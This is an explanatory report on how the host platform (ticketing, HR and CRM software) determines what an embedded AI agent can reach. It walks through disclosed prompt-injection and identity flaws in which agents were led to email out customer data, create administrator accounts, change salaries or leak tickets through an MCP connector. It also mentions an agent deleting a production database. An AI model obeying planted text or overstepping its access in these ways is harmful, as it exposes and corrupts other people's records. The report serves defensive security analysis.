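# How the Safety of an Embedded AI Model Depends on Its Host Software Platform

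## How a model works inside a ticketing, HR or IT platform

Large organisations run much of their daily business through a few software platforms. The help desk handles complaints in one, the personnel department keeps employment records in another, and the sales team looks up customers in a third. ServiceNow, Workday and Salesforce are among the biggest sellers of these platforms, and all three now build large language models into their products. A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that produces text in reply to text. The business software is the host platform, and the model inside it is an embedded assistant, which can read the platform's data and often change it.

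Anyone deciding whether to turn on such an assistant has to ask what happens when the model makes a mistake or someone tries to trick it. That depends partly on the model, but many security researchers now argue that it depends more on the surrounding software.

### Records, tickets and workflows

Such a platform is essentially a database with forms on top. Each item it stores, such as a sales lead, a laptop on loan or an employee's file, is a record. A ticket is a record of something that someone wants done, such as unlocking an account or fixing a printer. ServiceNow calls a ticket that reports a fault an incident. Records consist of fields. ServiceNow's (2025) instructions for summarising an incident list the fields its assistant uses: short description, description, state, priority, work notes, additional comments and, for a resolved ticket, resolution notes. State and priority come from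 short menus, but the description is free text that the person who reported the fault may have written.

Automated workflows handle some records without staff. ServiceNow defines an automated workflow as a trigger and one or more actions, and says in a press release that its platform runs more than 100 billion workflows a year (ServiceNow, 2026). The trigger can be a date, a change to a record or, according to ServiceNow's *Workflow Studio flow trigger types* (2026), an incoming email. A workflow triggered by email runs as the sender, or as a "Guest user" if the system does not recognise the sender. So a stranger's email could start a workflow inside a company long before anyone added a language model, but an administrator had already defined the steps, and the wording of the email could not add new ones.

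### What the assistants do

The simplest assistants only write text. ServiceNow (2025) says its assistant for IT departments summarizes tickets and chats and drafts closing notes for tickets. An agent also chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are operations the platform lets the model call. ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent* describes tools that create, look up, update and delete records. Workday (2026), whose platform holds personnel data, describes agents that carry out multistep tasks, some at an employee's request and some on a schedule.

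Vendors are pushing hard towards agents. When ServiceNow launched Otto in May 2026, Fortune (2026) summed up the company's pitch as a shift from AI as a helper to AI as a worker. Otto already handles over 90% of the IT requests from ServiceNow's own employees, according to Compare the Cloud's *ServiceNow Otto and expanded AI Control Tower aim to govern the enterprise*. Adoption is more limited elsewhere. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Your company’s AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* that six in ten companies have started deploying agents, but only one in ten has built anything autonomous.

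### One request from end to end

A fictional company with 5,000 employees keeps 200,000 IT tickets and 5,000 personnel files on one platform. It has an assistant that summarises tickets, updates records and sends email. The platform and assistant work as real vendors' documentation describes.

Three parties shape what happens inside the platform. The model vendor trains and supplies the model. The platform vendor makes the host platform and builds the model into it. The customer, here the fictional company, licenses the platform, configures it and stores its data there. A platform vendor can also be a model vendor. ServiceNow, for example, also develops models of its own. Salesforce gets some of its models from outside vendors such as OpenAI, and its *Trust Layer* mentions agreements that commit these vendors to retain none of the data.

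The request begins when a supplier who cannot open the invoicing portal emails the company's help desk. Before any model runs, a workflow turns the email into a ticket and copies the supplier's words into the description field. The customer controls this step because it decides whether outsiders may file tickets and which workflow handles their email.

A help-desk employee opens a ticket and presses a button to summarise it. In ServiceNow, the employee needs a particular role to do this, and the customer decides who has that role. But ServiceNow decides whether the summary feature is on by default, and for new customers it is.

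The platform builds a prompt, the full text sent to the model. The software that builds the prompt, and later offers the model tools and executes its calls, is called the harness. Salesforce's *Follow the Prompt Journey* describes an example at a credit-card company. The platform starts with a template of instructions and blanks. It fills the blanks with the client's name, address and history from the customer records, adds the conversation so far, then searches the company's help articles for a relevant passage to include. It retrieves only what the employee making the request has permission to see. Microsoft describes the same rule for Copilot, the assistant in its office software. Salesforce can also replace names and card numbers with placeholders before sending the prompt to the model, but it currently disables this masking for agents.

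The platform vendor writes the standard template and the retrieval code, and the customer can adjust what goes in and who may see it. A guide by Zorita on ServiceNow's website shows how to change which ticket fields reach the model. Whatever the settings, the finished prompt joins the vendor's instructions, the company's data and the supplier's email into one continuous text.

ServiceNow's documentation warns that data then moves from the customer's own installation to a central ServiceNow environment, which may be in another region, and possibly on to an outside cloud provider such as Microsoft Azure. The model returns either plain text or a tool call, and the model vendor mostly determines how it responds to a given prompt. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and supplies its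 inputs. The application around the model runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, after which the model may request another. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or something stops the loop. A few tools, including web search, run on Anthropic's own servers. For the tools that matter most here, those that read and change a customer's records, ordinary software handles the model's request and can block it before it has any effect.

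When the model tries to raise a ticket's priority, the platform first runs a check that the vendor built and the customer configured. ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* (2026) describes how the customer chooses the agent's tools and can put sensitive ones under supervised execution, which requires a person to confirm the action first. On Workday's platform, a tool runs on a user's behalf only if the user belongs to a security group that has permission for both the agent's skill and the underlying operation. Being allowed to talk to the agent therefore does not automatically give a user access to everything the agent can do.

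Last, the platform displays the result. In ServiceNow's older interface, the summary appears in a banner on the ticket, and the employee can edit it and save it to the work notes. The next summary draws on the work notes, among other fields, so the model's output can become part of a later prompt as text that an employee has approved.

### When the ticket is a trap

An attacker posing as a supplier could send an email containing a sentence aimed at the assistant. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that a model will read and the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives an example from recruitment in which a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it, and the model does. The candidate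 never had access to the screening system. An early paper on the technique, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), demonstrated it on purpose-built applications and on real ones, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists tickets, web pages and documents among the materials that can carry such text.

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely solved that problem with queries that keep commands and data separate. David C argues that a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some text as instructions and other text as data. Platforms do label the parts of a prompt, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as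 Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds, even when that contradicts the label.

Attackers usually want data. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) quotes NIST, the American standards body, which defines exfiltration as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". The attacker cannot read the company's records, so they need the assistant, which can, to read the records and send them out.

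Security engineers have known that pattern for decades. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. One user named the billing file for the debugging output. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the billing data was lost.

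A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence from the staff, with no way to state which one it was acting on. The code for writing output was correct when its programmers wrote it and, in Hardy's account, became wrong when the staff widened the compiler's permissions. David C applies the idea to language models but considers them "inherently confusable", whereas engineers can repair a classic confused deputy. On this view, a designer should assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the model can call.

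In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) lists three conditions that together leave a system open to data theft: it has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. An attacker who plants the right text can steal data from a system that meets all three. The fictional company's assistant does: it can reach private records, it reads some tickets written by strangers, and it sends email. Willison points to many disclosed flaws in commercial products that fit this pattern.

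The test covers theft only, and vandalism asks for less. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that once a model holds credentials or can act, an injection can change things as well as reveal them. An assistant that updates records can corrupt them with no way to send anything out. It may not even need an attacker. Lichtenberg reports a story that ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, told a conference audience, about an agent with excessive access that deleted a company's production database, backups included, in nine seconds. (McDermott was there to sell the remedy.)

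### What the host decides

This suggests a testable hypothesis that, for a given model, the host platform determines what an error can reach. Suppose the fictional company keeps the same model and receives the same malicious ticket, and only the platform changes. If the assistant receives only the text of that ticket and has no tools, the ticket can only cause a bad summary. If it can search everything a help-desk employee can, an error can reach 200,000 tickets. If it runs under its own account, which can also open the personnel files, an error can reach 205,000 records, including 5,000 personnel records whose exposure could lead to lawsuits.

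Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, puts a similar idea in symbols. An agent is a tuple A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which they run and P the privileges available. Risk arises when P exceeds what the task requires and spreads through T, especially under the influence of untrusted text. Goel ran a small experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and five tools. In four scenarios, with ten runs each, the agent went beyond its task in 40% to 100% of runs. When Goel repeated the runs with light defences, such as a shorter list of permitted tools and an environment cleared of secrets, unsafe behaviour dropped substantially. Eighty runs on coding and cloud chores are weak evidence about any particular help desk, but the comparison is relevant because the model stayed the same while its tools and environment changed.

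The evidence only partly supports the rival view that sufficiently robust models will make the host a minor matter. On this view, if a model never mistakes a supplier's email for an order, it hardly matters how many files it could have opened. Ye and colleagues tested six models as agents summarising a web page, and ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against five of them. But a different attack, which the team designed, succeeded against the same models 56 to 70% of the time. The models date from 2025, and later ones may well resist more.

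A low attack success rate offers limited protection because an attacker can file many tickets. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and attempts were independent, fifty tickets would give a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, that at least one got through. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that ignores one email will probably ignore a copy of it, but an attacker can reword the email. Willison makes the same criticism of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, a rate that is too low for web security. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. That argument is based on how today's models work, so it might not hold for a different design.

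Both views can be partly right. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of attack tests built on working agent applications, treats an attack's success as depending on both how the agent interprets the text and what controls its environment enforces. The proposition also concerns a model's reach, not how often it errs. If the assistant tells a help-desk employee that a suspicious email looks routine, it has stayed within its permissions and sent nothing, so no access rule on the platform would have caught the mistake.

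## Finding out whose permissions the assistant uses

Each time the fictional company's assistant opens a ticket, the platform checks what a particular account is allowed to do. That account may belong to the help-desk employee who pressed the button or to a piece of software. Its permissions limit what the assistant can reach if it is deceived, so anyone deciding whether to switch the assistant on should find out early which account it uses.

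An assistant often has more than one identity, so a single settings page may not show whose permissions it uses. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that every agent, and every workflow that calls agents, has its own identity setting. According to Workday's *Agent Security*, an agent on its platform can have two accounts, one for requests from employees and one for jobs that start on a schedule or after an event. Glean's agents work across other companies' software, and its *Agent identity* describes identities that apply tool by tool. One agent might read a log under its own account and leave another step to a person.

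### Three designs

By default, ServiceNow's and Glean's agents use the permissions of whoever invoked them. Microsoft says that an agent working this way in a Teams chat "can only see and do what you can". The main advantage is that switching the assistant on gives nobody new access. An employee who cannot open a colleague's personnel file cannot read it through the assistant either. The customer also does not have to design a second set of permissions in addition to the one it has for staff.

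An assistant that borrows an employee's permissions gets access for the employee's whole job, which is more than a single request needs. Glean gives the example of an agent that inherits access to everything an executive can see. Borrowed permissions also make logs harder to interpret, because in connected systems the agent's actions look like the employee's own. Workday addresses this by recording both the agent that performed each transaction and the employee on whose behalf it acted. Scheduled jobs are also a problem, because no employee is present whose permissions the agent can borrow. Glean warns that an agent running on someone's login fails silently when that login expires.

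With a service account, the agent has the same permissions whoever asks. ServiceNow calls such an account an AI user and recommends it only for a specific need, typically a task that requires privileges the person asking lacks. For example, an employee may need a software licence but not have the right to assign one. An agent using the employee's permissions would fail, but ServiceNow explains that an agent with a suitably privileged AI user succeeds "even when invoked by a user with lower privileges." Glean, which sells this option, reasonably adds that companies without it often give more people direct access instead, which spreads powerful logins around the organisation.

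The same feature makes service accounts dangerous. Goel describes a company-wide assistant for programmers that runs on the company's own credentials. Without finding any software flaw, a programmer who has no access to a project can ask the assistant to fetch the project's source code, and so can an attacker who has taken over that programmer's login. This is the confused deputy problem from the Tymshare story, except that here the customer chose to give the assistant the extra authority.

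Microsoft similarly warns that anyone who can talk to an agent with its own identity may get answers "based on the agent's full access" unless guardrails prevent it. Elsewhere, Microsoft says that Copilot and its agents reach only data that the individual user may access. The two statements cover different kinds of agent, but a customer who read only the second could easily assume that every agent is limited to the user's permissions.

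An agent can also have a narrow identity of its own. Like a typical service account, this is a login that belongs to software, and the only difference is that an administrator gives it fewer permissions. When a Workday customer activates an agent's background skill, the platform creates a security group for the skill, and the customer must attach that group to the policies the job requires. These limits stay the same no matter who benefits from the agent's work, even if it is the chief executive. Glean points out that revoking one of an agent's credentials immediately cuts the agent off from the corresponding system.

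The drawback of a narrow identity is that someone has to work out exactly what access the task needs, and do it again when the task changes. The identity can also gain access over time. Glean describes the scope an administrator sets as the most access the agent "will ever have", but Microsoft describes the access of agents with their own user identity as "persistent, accumulative". Colleagues can share a file with such an agent or forward it an email, and the agent may later use the contents in a reply to somebody else.

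### Combining the employee's permissions with the agent's

Several vendors let the agent do only what both the agent and the employee have permission to do. Workday applies this rule to requests from employees, and Microsoft applies it in Business Central, its business-management software. For example, a Business Central agent with permission to read stock items still cannot read them for a user who lacks that permission.

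ServiceNow's version, called role masking, works on roles, which are named bundles of permissions. The agent runs with only the roles that the employee has and an administrator has approved for the agent. If a help-desk manager has roles for tickets, staff rosters and budget reports, but the agent is approved only for the ticket role, it can work only on tickets. Without a mask it could inherit all three roles, and ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* presents the feature as a way to prevent this excess access. If a workflow with its own approved list calls the agent, the agent keeps only the roles that the employee has and both lists include, so each mask can remove roles but never add any.

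Masks do not apply to an AI user, according to ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, an exception that an administrator could easily miss. If a workflow runs with the employee's permissions but calls an agent that runs as an AI user, the narrowed roles still determine whether the workflow may call the agent, but the agent then acts with every role of the AI user's account. A mask on the workflow is therefore little evidence that the agents beneath it are restricted until someone has checked the identity setting of each one.

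### Why the access rules pass during an injection

Once the platform has identified which account is acting, it applies access rules at several levels. A role-level rule might let recruiters open job applications. A field-level rule can hide part of a record, so that a manager sees an employee's start date but not their bank details. Workday checks both the category of data and the individual field when an agent uses a skill for an employee.

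ServiceNow also has rules for who may invoke each agent. Customers evidently mistake these for limits on the agent itself, which ServiceNow calls "a common source of confusion". ServiceNow says new installations now block everyone from invoking agents until an administrator sets these rules. That is a sensible default, but it does not affect what the agent can reach once it is running.

Suppose the assistant at the fictional company uses the help-desk employee's permissions when it reads the malicious ticket. The planted text leads it to search old tickets for passwords that colleagues typed into them and email what it finds to the supplier. The platform confirms that the employee may use the assistant. The role-level rule allows the search because reading old tickets is part of the employee's job. The field-level rule allows it too, because the whole help desk can read the description field.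 The rule on emailing suppliers also allows the email.

All of these answers are correct. An access rule takes an account, an operation and a record or field, and returns yes or no. The planted text changed the reason for the request but none of these inputs, and the rule has no input for a reason.

An agent can act insecurely even when its access controls work perfectly, so Salesforce's *Agentforce Implementation Guide* goes too far when it says that agents respect standard access controls "so they always act securely." ServiceNow's *Permissions-based access control* claims only that agents face the same limits as standard users. But a human with those permissions would probably wonder why a supplier wanted other people's passwords, and their employer relies on that hesitation without having written it into a rule.

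The rules still limit the damage. If the assistant followed the planted text and requested colleagues' salaries, the platform would deny the request because the help-desk employee's permissions don't cover them. So it helps to count what planted text could reach under each design.

### Counting the records a deceived assistant can reach

Suppose a help-desk employee at the fictional company can open all 200,000 tickets but only their own personnel file. The service account can open everything, including all 5,000 personnel files. The narrow identity can open only the 2,000 tickets that are unresolved at any moment. Under a fourth design, the platform gives the assistant only the ticket on the screen and the personnel file of the person who filed it.

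| Whose permissions the assistant uses | Tickets | Personnel files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The help-desk employee's | 200,000 | 1 | 200,001 |
| A broad service account's | 200,000 | 5,000 | 205,000 |
| Its own, for unresolved tickets only | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Only the open ticket and the requester's file | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The supplier has no personnel file, so for the malicious ticket the last total drops to one record, which is the supplier's own email.

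The figure in the first row depends heavily on who is using the assistant. Employees file 40 tickets each on average, if outsiders' tickets are few enough to ignore. A deceived assistant could therefore reach about 41 records through an ordinary employee who can see only their own tickets and file. Through an administrator who can open everything, it could reach 205,000, as many as through the service account. The risk of borrowed permissions therefore depends on the most privileged person likely to open a stranger's ticket with the assistant switched on. A role mask that leaves out the personnel roles reduces the administrator's total to 200,000 and puts the files most likely to cause a lawsuit out of reach.

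Narrow access makes an assistant less useful. If it cannot open resolved tickets, it cannot look up how a colleague fixed the same fault last month. Real products fall between letting the assistant see everything and letting it see only one ticket. *Agent identity*, from the data storage and analysis company Snowflake, describes limiting an agent to part of what the user's roles allow. Microsoft filters unrelated deals out of what its Sales Development Agent sees before the agent answers a customer, and this filtering happens outside the model. Because such limits depend on the task, they come closer than role-level rules to checking the purpose of a request.

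These totals are upper limits, since someone may notice before an assistant gets through 200,000 tickets. They also don't reflect how sensitive each record is, or whether the assistant can change the records or only read them. A single personnel file can matter more than a thousand complaints about printers. Even so, the gap between 205,000 and two is so large that no plausible difference in the records' value would make the broad service account the safer choice.

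### BodySnatcher: acting as any user

Borrowed permissions protect a customer only if the platform correctly identifies the person making a request. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, reported a flaw in how ServiceNow did this. AppOmni named it BodySnatcher. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

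The flaw began with ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, which matches an employee's message to a fixed workflow, such as resetting a password. Employees can use it from outside programs such as Slack. The outside program first sends a secret, which works like a password, to show that it is approved. The platform then links the person using the program to a ServiceNow account and carries out everything that follows under that account.

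When ServiceNow opened this route to AI agents, it added new connections that used the same secret at every customer, so anyone who learned the secret could reach any customer's system that had the connections switched on. The connections also accepted an email address as sufficient proof of a user's identity. An outsider with the secret and an employee's email address could therefore act as that employee without logging in, bypassing the company's single sign-on and second-factor checks.

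AppOmni considers the risk from these two faults alone "relatively minimal". A fixed workflow can do only what its developer specified. The worst outcome Costello found was that an attacker could message human support staff in a trusted colleague's name and ask them for a favour. But the staff's replies went to an address the attacker did not control, so the attacker could not hold a conversation.

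Agents removed that limit because they take a request in ordinary language and work out the steps themselves. ServiceNow's product came with an example agent that could create records in any table, including the tables that hold user accounts and their roles. Costello showed that an outsider posing as an administrator could have the agent create a new account and give it administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation, but the request went to the outsider, who could approve it.

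An agent only had to be active for a user with the necessary permissions to call it outside testing. Costello writes that people generally believed it also had to be deployed to a chat channel. He told TechInformed that every powerful agent a company builds gives an attacker more to work with.

The agent never exceeded the permissions of the account it was using. Administrators may create accounts, so the access rules allowed the agent to create one. ServiceNow, which wrote the catalogue entry, filed the weakness under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That label fits AppOmni's account of where most of the harm came from, though the weakness could equally be called a failure to check identity.

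A better model probably would not have prevented this. The model received a plain request that the platform had attributed to an administrator, for a task that administrators do perform. No instruction was hidden in a document. A more cautious model might have refused to give such power to a new account with an outside email address, which Costello mentions as a warning sign for investigators. But the model had no way to check who was asking, and an agent that refused administrators' routine work would soon be switched off.

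ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the powerful agent. In October 2025, it updated the installations it hosts. Customers who run their own had to apply the update themselves. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in January 2026.

AppOmni describes the repairs as "point-in-time fixes" and says customers can recreate the same conditions. A company's own connections, or those it buys from others, may still link accounts based only on an email address. Changing a setting is not enough to require a second factor, because the script that links the accounts must also carry out the check. Customers can also build agents as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed, and AppOmni recommends reviewing any new agent before it goes live.

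Forgotten agents are another risk, since an active agent may be callable even if nobody uses it. ServiceNow's management console flags agents that have been idle for more than 90 days. Costello told TechInformed that after an attack, investigators can't tell from the conversation logs whether someone faked the identity of the user who started the conversation, so they have to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found, but it sells a product that watches for problems of this kind, so its ranking deserves some caution. Still, the risks it lists are concrete, and customers can check for most of them without buying anything.

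### The agent that changed salaries

ServiceNow's own security team found a simpler problem in a 2025 test. The testers persuaded an agent meant for routine HR requests to change employees' salaries. The agent had access to a function that could write to the pay database, and nothing stopped it from using that function in a way its designers did not intend. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports the test second-hand, from an interview that Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer, gave to Analytics India Magazine.

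Cross writes in the summary that the testers manipulated an agent with read access into writing data. That cannot be quite right, because persuasion cannot give an agent write permission, and the article later mentions the writing function. Cross does not say whose permissions the agent was using. If it was using an ordinary employee's, working access rules should have blocked the change. Presumably the testers were acting as someone with permission to change pay, or the agent had an account with that permission.

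A better model might well have helped here, because the testers had to talk the agent into misbehaving and a model less open to persuasion could have refused. But it could also have refused nine attempts and given in on the tenth. Removing the writing function would have protected the salaries whichever model the agent used, and an agent that answers questions about leave does not need that function. According to Cross, Casey concluded that governance had failed in what the agent was allowed to do. ServiceNow sells controls for this, but the argument applies to any company's controls.

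### McHire: a robust chatbot and an open database

According to the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, 90% of McDonald's franchisees use the recruitment site McHire. Applicants chat with Olivia, a Paradox.ai bot that collects their contact details and the shifts they can work. In *Would you like an IDOR with that*, Carroll and Curry describe looking into the site in June 2025 after reading complaints that Olivia was talking nonsense.

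The researchers' attempts at prompt injection failed, apparently because the chatbot chose from a list of preset replies. They then found that an administrator login for a test restaurant accepted an easily guessed default username and password. Once logged in, they discovered that when a restaurant's account requested an applicant's details, the system did not check whether that person had applied to that restaurant. By the researchers' count, the two faults together gave access to the data of more than 64 million applicants, including names, addresses, phone numbers and a token that would have let someone log in to the site as the applicant.

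Paradox.ai confirmed both faults but disputed the scale. According to its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), most of the chat records did not identify a candidate or contain personal information. If the researchers' figure counts chat records, as it seems to, fewer than half that many people may have been affected. The company says the researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained personal details, and that nobody else had used the account since 2019. It accepted responsibility for the issue, and it withdrew the login and fixed the missing check within hours of the report.

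Paradox.ai also said that the incident affected only one client. Krebs on Security (2025) soon reported that malware had stolen a Paradox.ai developer's passwords that same June. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for several other large clients' accounts. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked. The company had passed two security audits in 2019, the year someone last used the test account. It told Krebs that it had not held its contractors to its internal standards at the time.

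McHire's chatbot withstood the only attack the researchers tried on it, so a better model would have made no difference. A better password would have kept them out, but it would not have fixed the larger security flaw. Carroll and Curry say that anyone with a McHire account and access to any restaurant's inbox could have retrieved the same data. The administrator role let users open applicants' records, and no rule on individual records limited users to those from their own restaurant. An assistant using a restaurant manager's permissions would have looked safe on its settings page, which would have shown access to a single restaurant, but it could have reached the whole database.

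## Finding where outsiders can write text that the model reads

Permissions limit what a deceived assistant can reach. An attacker has to get text to the model to deceive it, so anyone deciding whether to switch an assistant on needs a list of the places where outsiders can write such text.

### Listing the entry points

Published lists of these places are a reasonable start. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, a security company's assessment of Microsoft's tool for building agents, lists web chat, Teams, email, forms and messaging apps. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap*, adds shared documents, PDFs and email signatures. But no general list covers the forms and connections that a particular company's administrators have added over the years.

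Starting at the model and working backwards is more reliable. The administrator lists every field and document the assistant reads, then identifies who can write in each one, either directly or because somebody copies their words in. ServiceNow's summary feature, for example, reads seven fields of a resolved ticket. At the fictional company, the supplier's email fills the short description and the description, and the supplier's replies become additional comments. State and priority are chosen from menus, so nobody can enter free text there. Only staff write the work notes and resolution notes, but they paste customers' emails into them and save the assistant's summaries there. An outsider's words can therefore reach five of the seven fields, and in two of those they appear under an employee's name.

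The same exercise across a whole platform produces something like this:

| Entry point | Who can write there | Who later causes the assistant to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Anyone on the internet | A salesperson who asks about the new lead |
| Email that becomes a ticket | Anyone who knows the address | The help-desk employee who summarises the ticket |
| Customer comments | The customer, or whoever has taken over their account | A specialist or manager who inherits the ticket |
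| Chat transcript | Anyone who can open the chat | A supervisor who reviews the conversation |
| Job application and attachments | Any applicant | A recruiter who asks for a comparison of candidates |
| Shared document | Anyone with editing rights, including partners | Any employee whose question leads the assistant to that document |
| Record synced from another system | Anyone who can write in the other system | An employee who may never use the other system |

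Some of the clearest cases involve email. Researchers at the security company Zenity built a replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio. A single email got the replica to send customer data to the attacker. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), though written with an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, calls this one "sobering reading".

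In a customer chat, the outsider writes to the model directly, without waiting for an employee. Tenable (2025), another security company, built an agent to handle customer requests, gave it restrictive instructions, and still got it to leak sensitive data. The chat transcript can become a second entry point if someone later asks an assistant to summarise it.

Attachments can contain text that a human reader does not see. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports that hidden text has turned up in a US court filing. A recruiter who has read a CV on screen therefore cannot be sure of having seen all the text the model will read.

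Records synced from another system are probably the easiest to overlook. Many companies connect Zendesk, which handles customer support, to Jira, where programmers track their work, so that a support email automatically becomes a Jira ticket. *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (Willison, 2025) describes a Zenity demonstration in which text planted in a support ticket reached a programmer's coding assistant this way. An administrator who checked only Jira's user list would have wrongly concluded that outsiders could not write there.

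Researchers ran all of these demonstrations, but criminals are now developing their own tools for indirect prompt injection against agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

### Text that waits in a record

An outsider who plants text in a database record usually has almost no permissions on the platform, and the text does nothing while it sits there. It becomes dangerous when someone with more permissions asks the assistant about the record, because the assistant may then act on the text with that person's permissions. This attack, called stored injection, does not require the attacker to know who will ask about the record or when.

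Suppose a help-desk employee at the fictional company asks the assistant to summarise the malicious ticket on Monday, and the model does not act on the planted text. On Thursday an administrator investigating a fault in the invoicing portal asks the assistant to compare every ticket that mentions the portal. The model reads the same text again, but this time the assistant can open all 5,000 personnel files. Blocking the supplier's address on Tuesday would not have prevented this, because the ticket was already stored.

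Because of the delay, a company that switches on an assistant also exposes it to years of text that strangers have already written. Most of that text is harmless, since few people were writing for AI assistants five years ago, but recent submissions are worth checking. After the ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce's agents, the security company Noma advised customers to audit their existing lead records, according to SecurityBuzz's *Salesforce Vulnerability Chain Exposes AI Agent Risks*.

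With some agents, planted text takes effect as soon as it arrives. Salesforce, for example, describes sales agents that watch for new leads and reply to them without anyone starting the process. Since no employee is involved, what the text can reach depends on the agent's own account. Attacks that require nothing from the victim are called zero-click. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three zero-click attacks against Microsoft 365 Copilot, all using email, a year after a similar flaw called EchoLeak.

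### Support tickets and Atlassian's connector

An assistant can read tickets without being part of the ticketing software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* (2025) reports that Atlassian, which makes Jira, launched a connector in May 2025 that lets outside AI models read and change records on its platform. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to data and tools.

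A month later, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of the security company Cato Networks showed in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol* how an outsider could exploit it. They filed a malicious ticket through Atlassian's help-desk product, as an outsider would. A support engineer then used a model to process the ticket through the connector. The model acted on the planted text with the engineer's permissions, retrieved internal data and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider, who never had access to the connector, could read it.

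The researchers also describe a slower attack, which they did not demonstrate. An attacker takes over the email account of a partner company and files a request for a product improvement. Some time later, a product manager uses the assistant to answer the request, and the assistant leaves misleading comments on other open tickets. The next day, a colleague who never saw the original request acts on one of those comments and suffers the harm.

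Cato does not mention a patch and calls the problem a pattern, not one vendor's flaw. It recommends blocking the connector's tools for creating and editing records, or at least raising an alert when a model calls them. Cato sells a product that can do this. In *A note to Atlassian customers*, Atlassian gives a general warning about connecting models through MCP. It describes models as "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions" and leaves the precautions largely to customers.

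Waizel and colleagues showed that this route exists but did not report how often it works. A company can therefore have this problem even with its ticketing platform's own assistant switched off, if one employee connects an outside model.

### Public forms in Copilot Studio and Agentforce

Capsule Security found a similar weakness in forms, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). The first case, which Capsule named ShareLeak, affected agents that customers build in Copilot Studio to handle forms submitted through SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents and lists. The platform added the submitter's comment to the agent's instructions without reliably separating the two. Text planted in the comment could take control of the agent, which then read customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected lists and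 emailed them out. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious, but the agent still sent the data.

Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, according to a timeline in ThreatCluster's *Microsoft and Salesforce Address AI Agent Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities* (2026). Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and applied the patch on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw's entry in the public catalogue is MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). That title names the effect but not the cause, so a customer searching the catalogue's titles for prompt injection would miss it.

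In the second case, PipeLeak, the planted text came in through a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked an agent in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, to review the resulting lead, the agent followed the instructions in that text. It could also retrieve many other leads and email them out, so a single form submission could expose much of a sales database.

Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the route by which the data left "configuration-specific", because customers could have required a person to approve the agent's emails. Capsule objected that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. That is a fair objection for an agent that answers thousands of enquiries, less so for one that sends a few emails a day. But an optional setting protects only the customers who know about it, and Salesforce seems to have come round to that view. Claw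 Times, a news aggregator, says the company later told VentureBeat that it had fixed the scenario and made human confirmation the default for agents' emails. (The same article says Microsoft's patch failed, which CSO Online does not report.)

Neither repair could remove the underlying weakness. SalesBleed, another set of flaws in Agentforce that began with prompt injection, came five months after Capsule's disclosure (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*).

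### Why models confuse data with instructions

When an agent looks up a ticket, the model receives it labeled as tool output and should use its contents without following any instructions in it.

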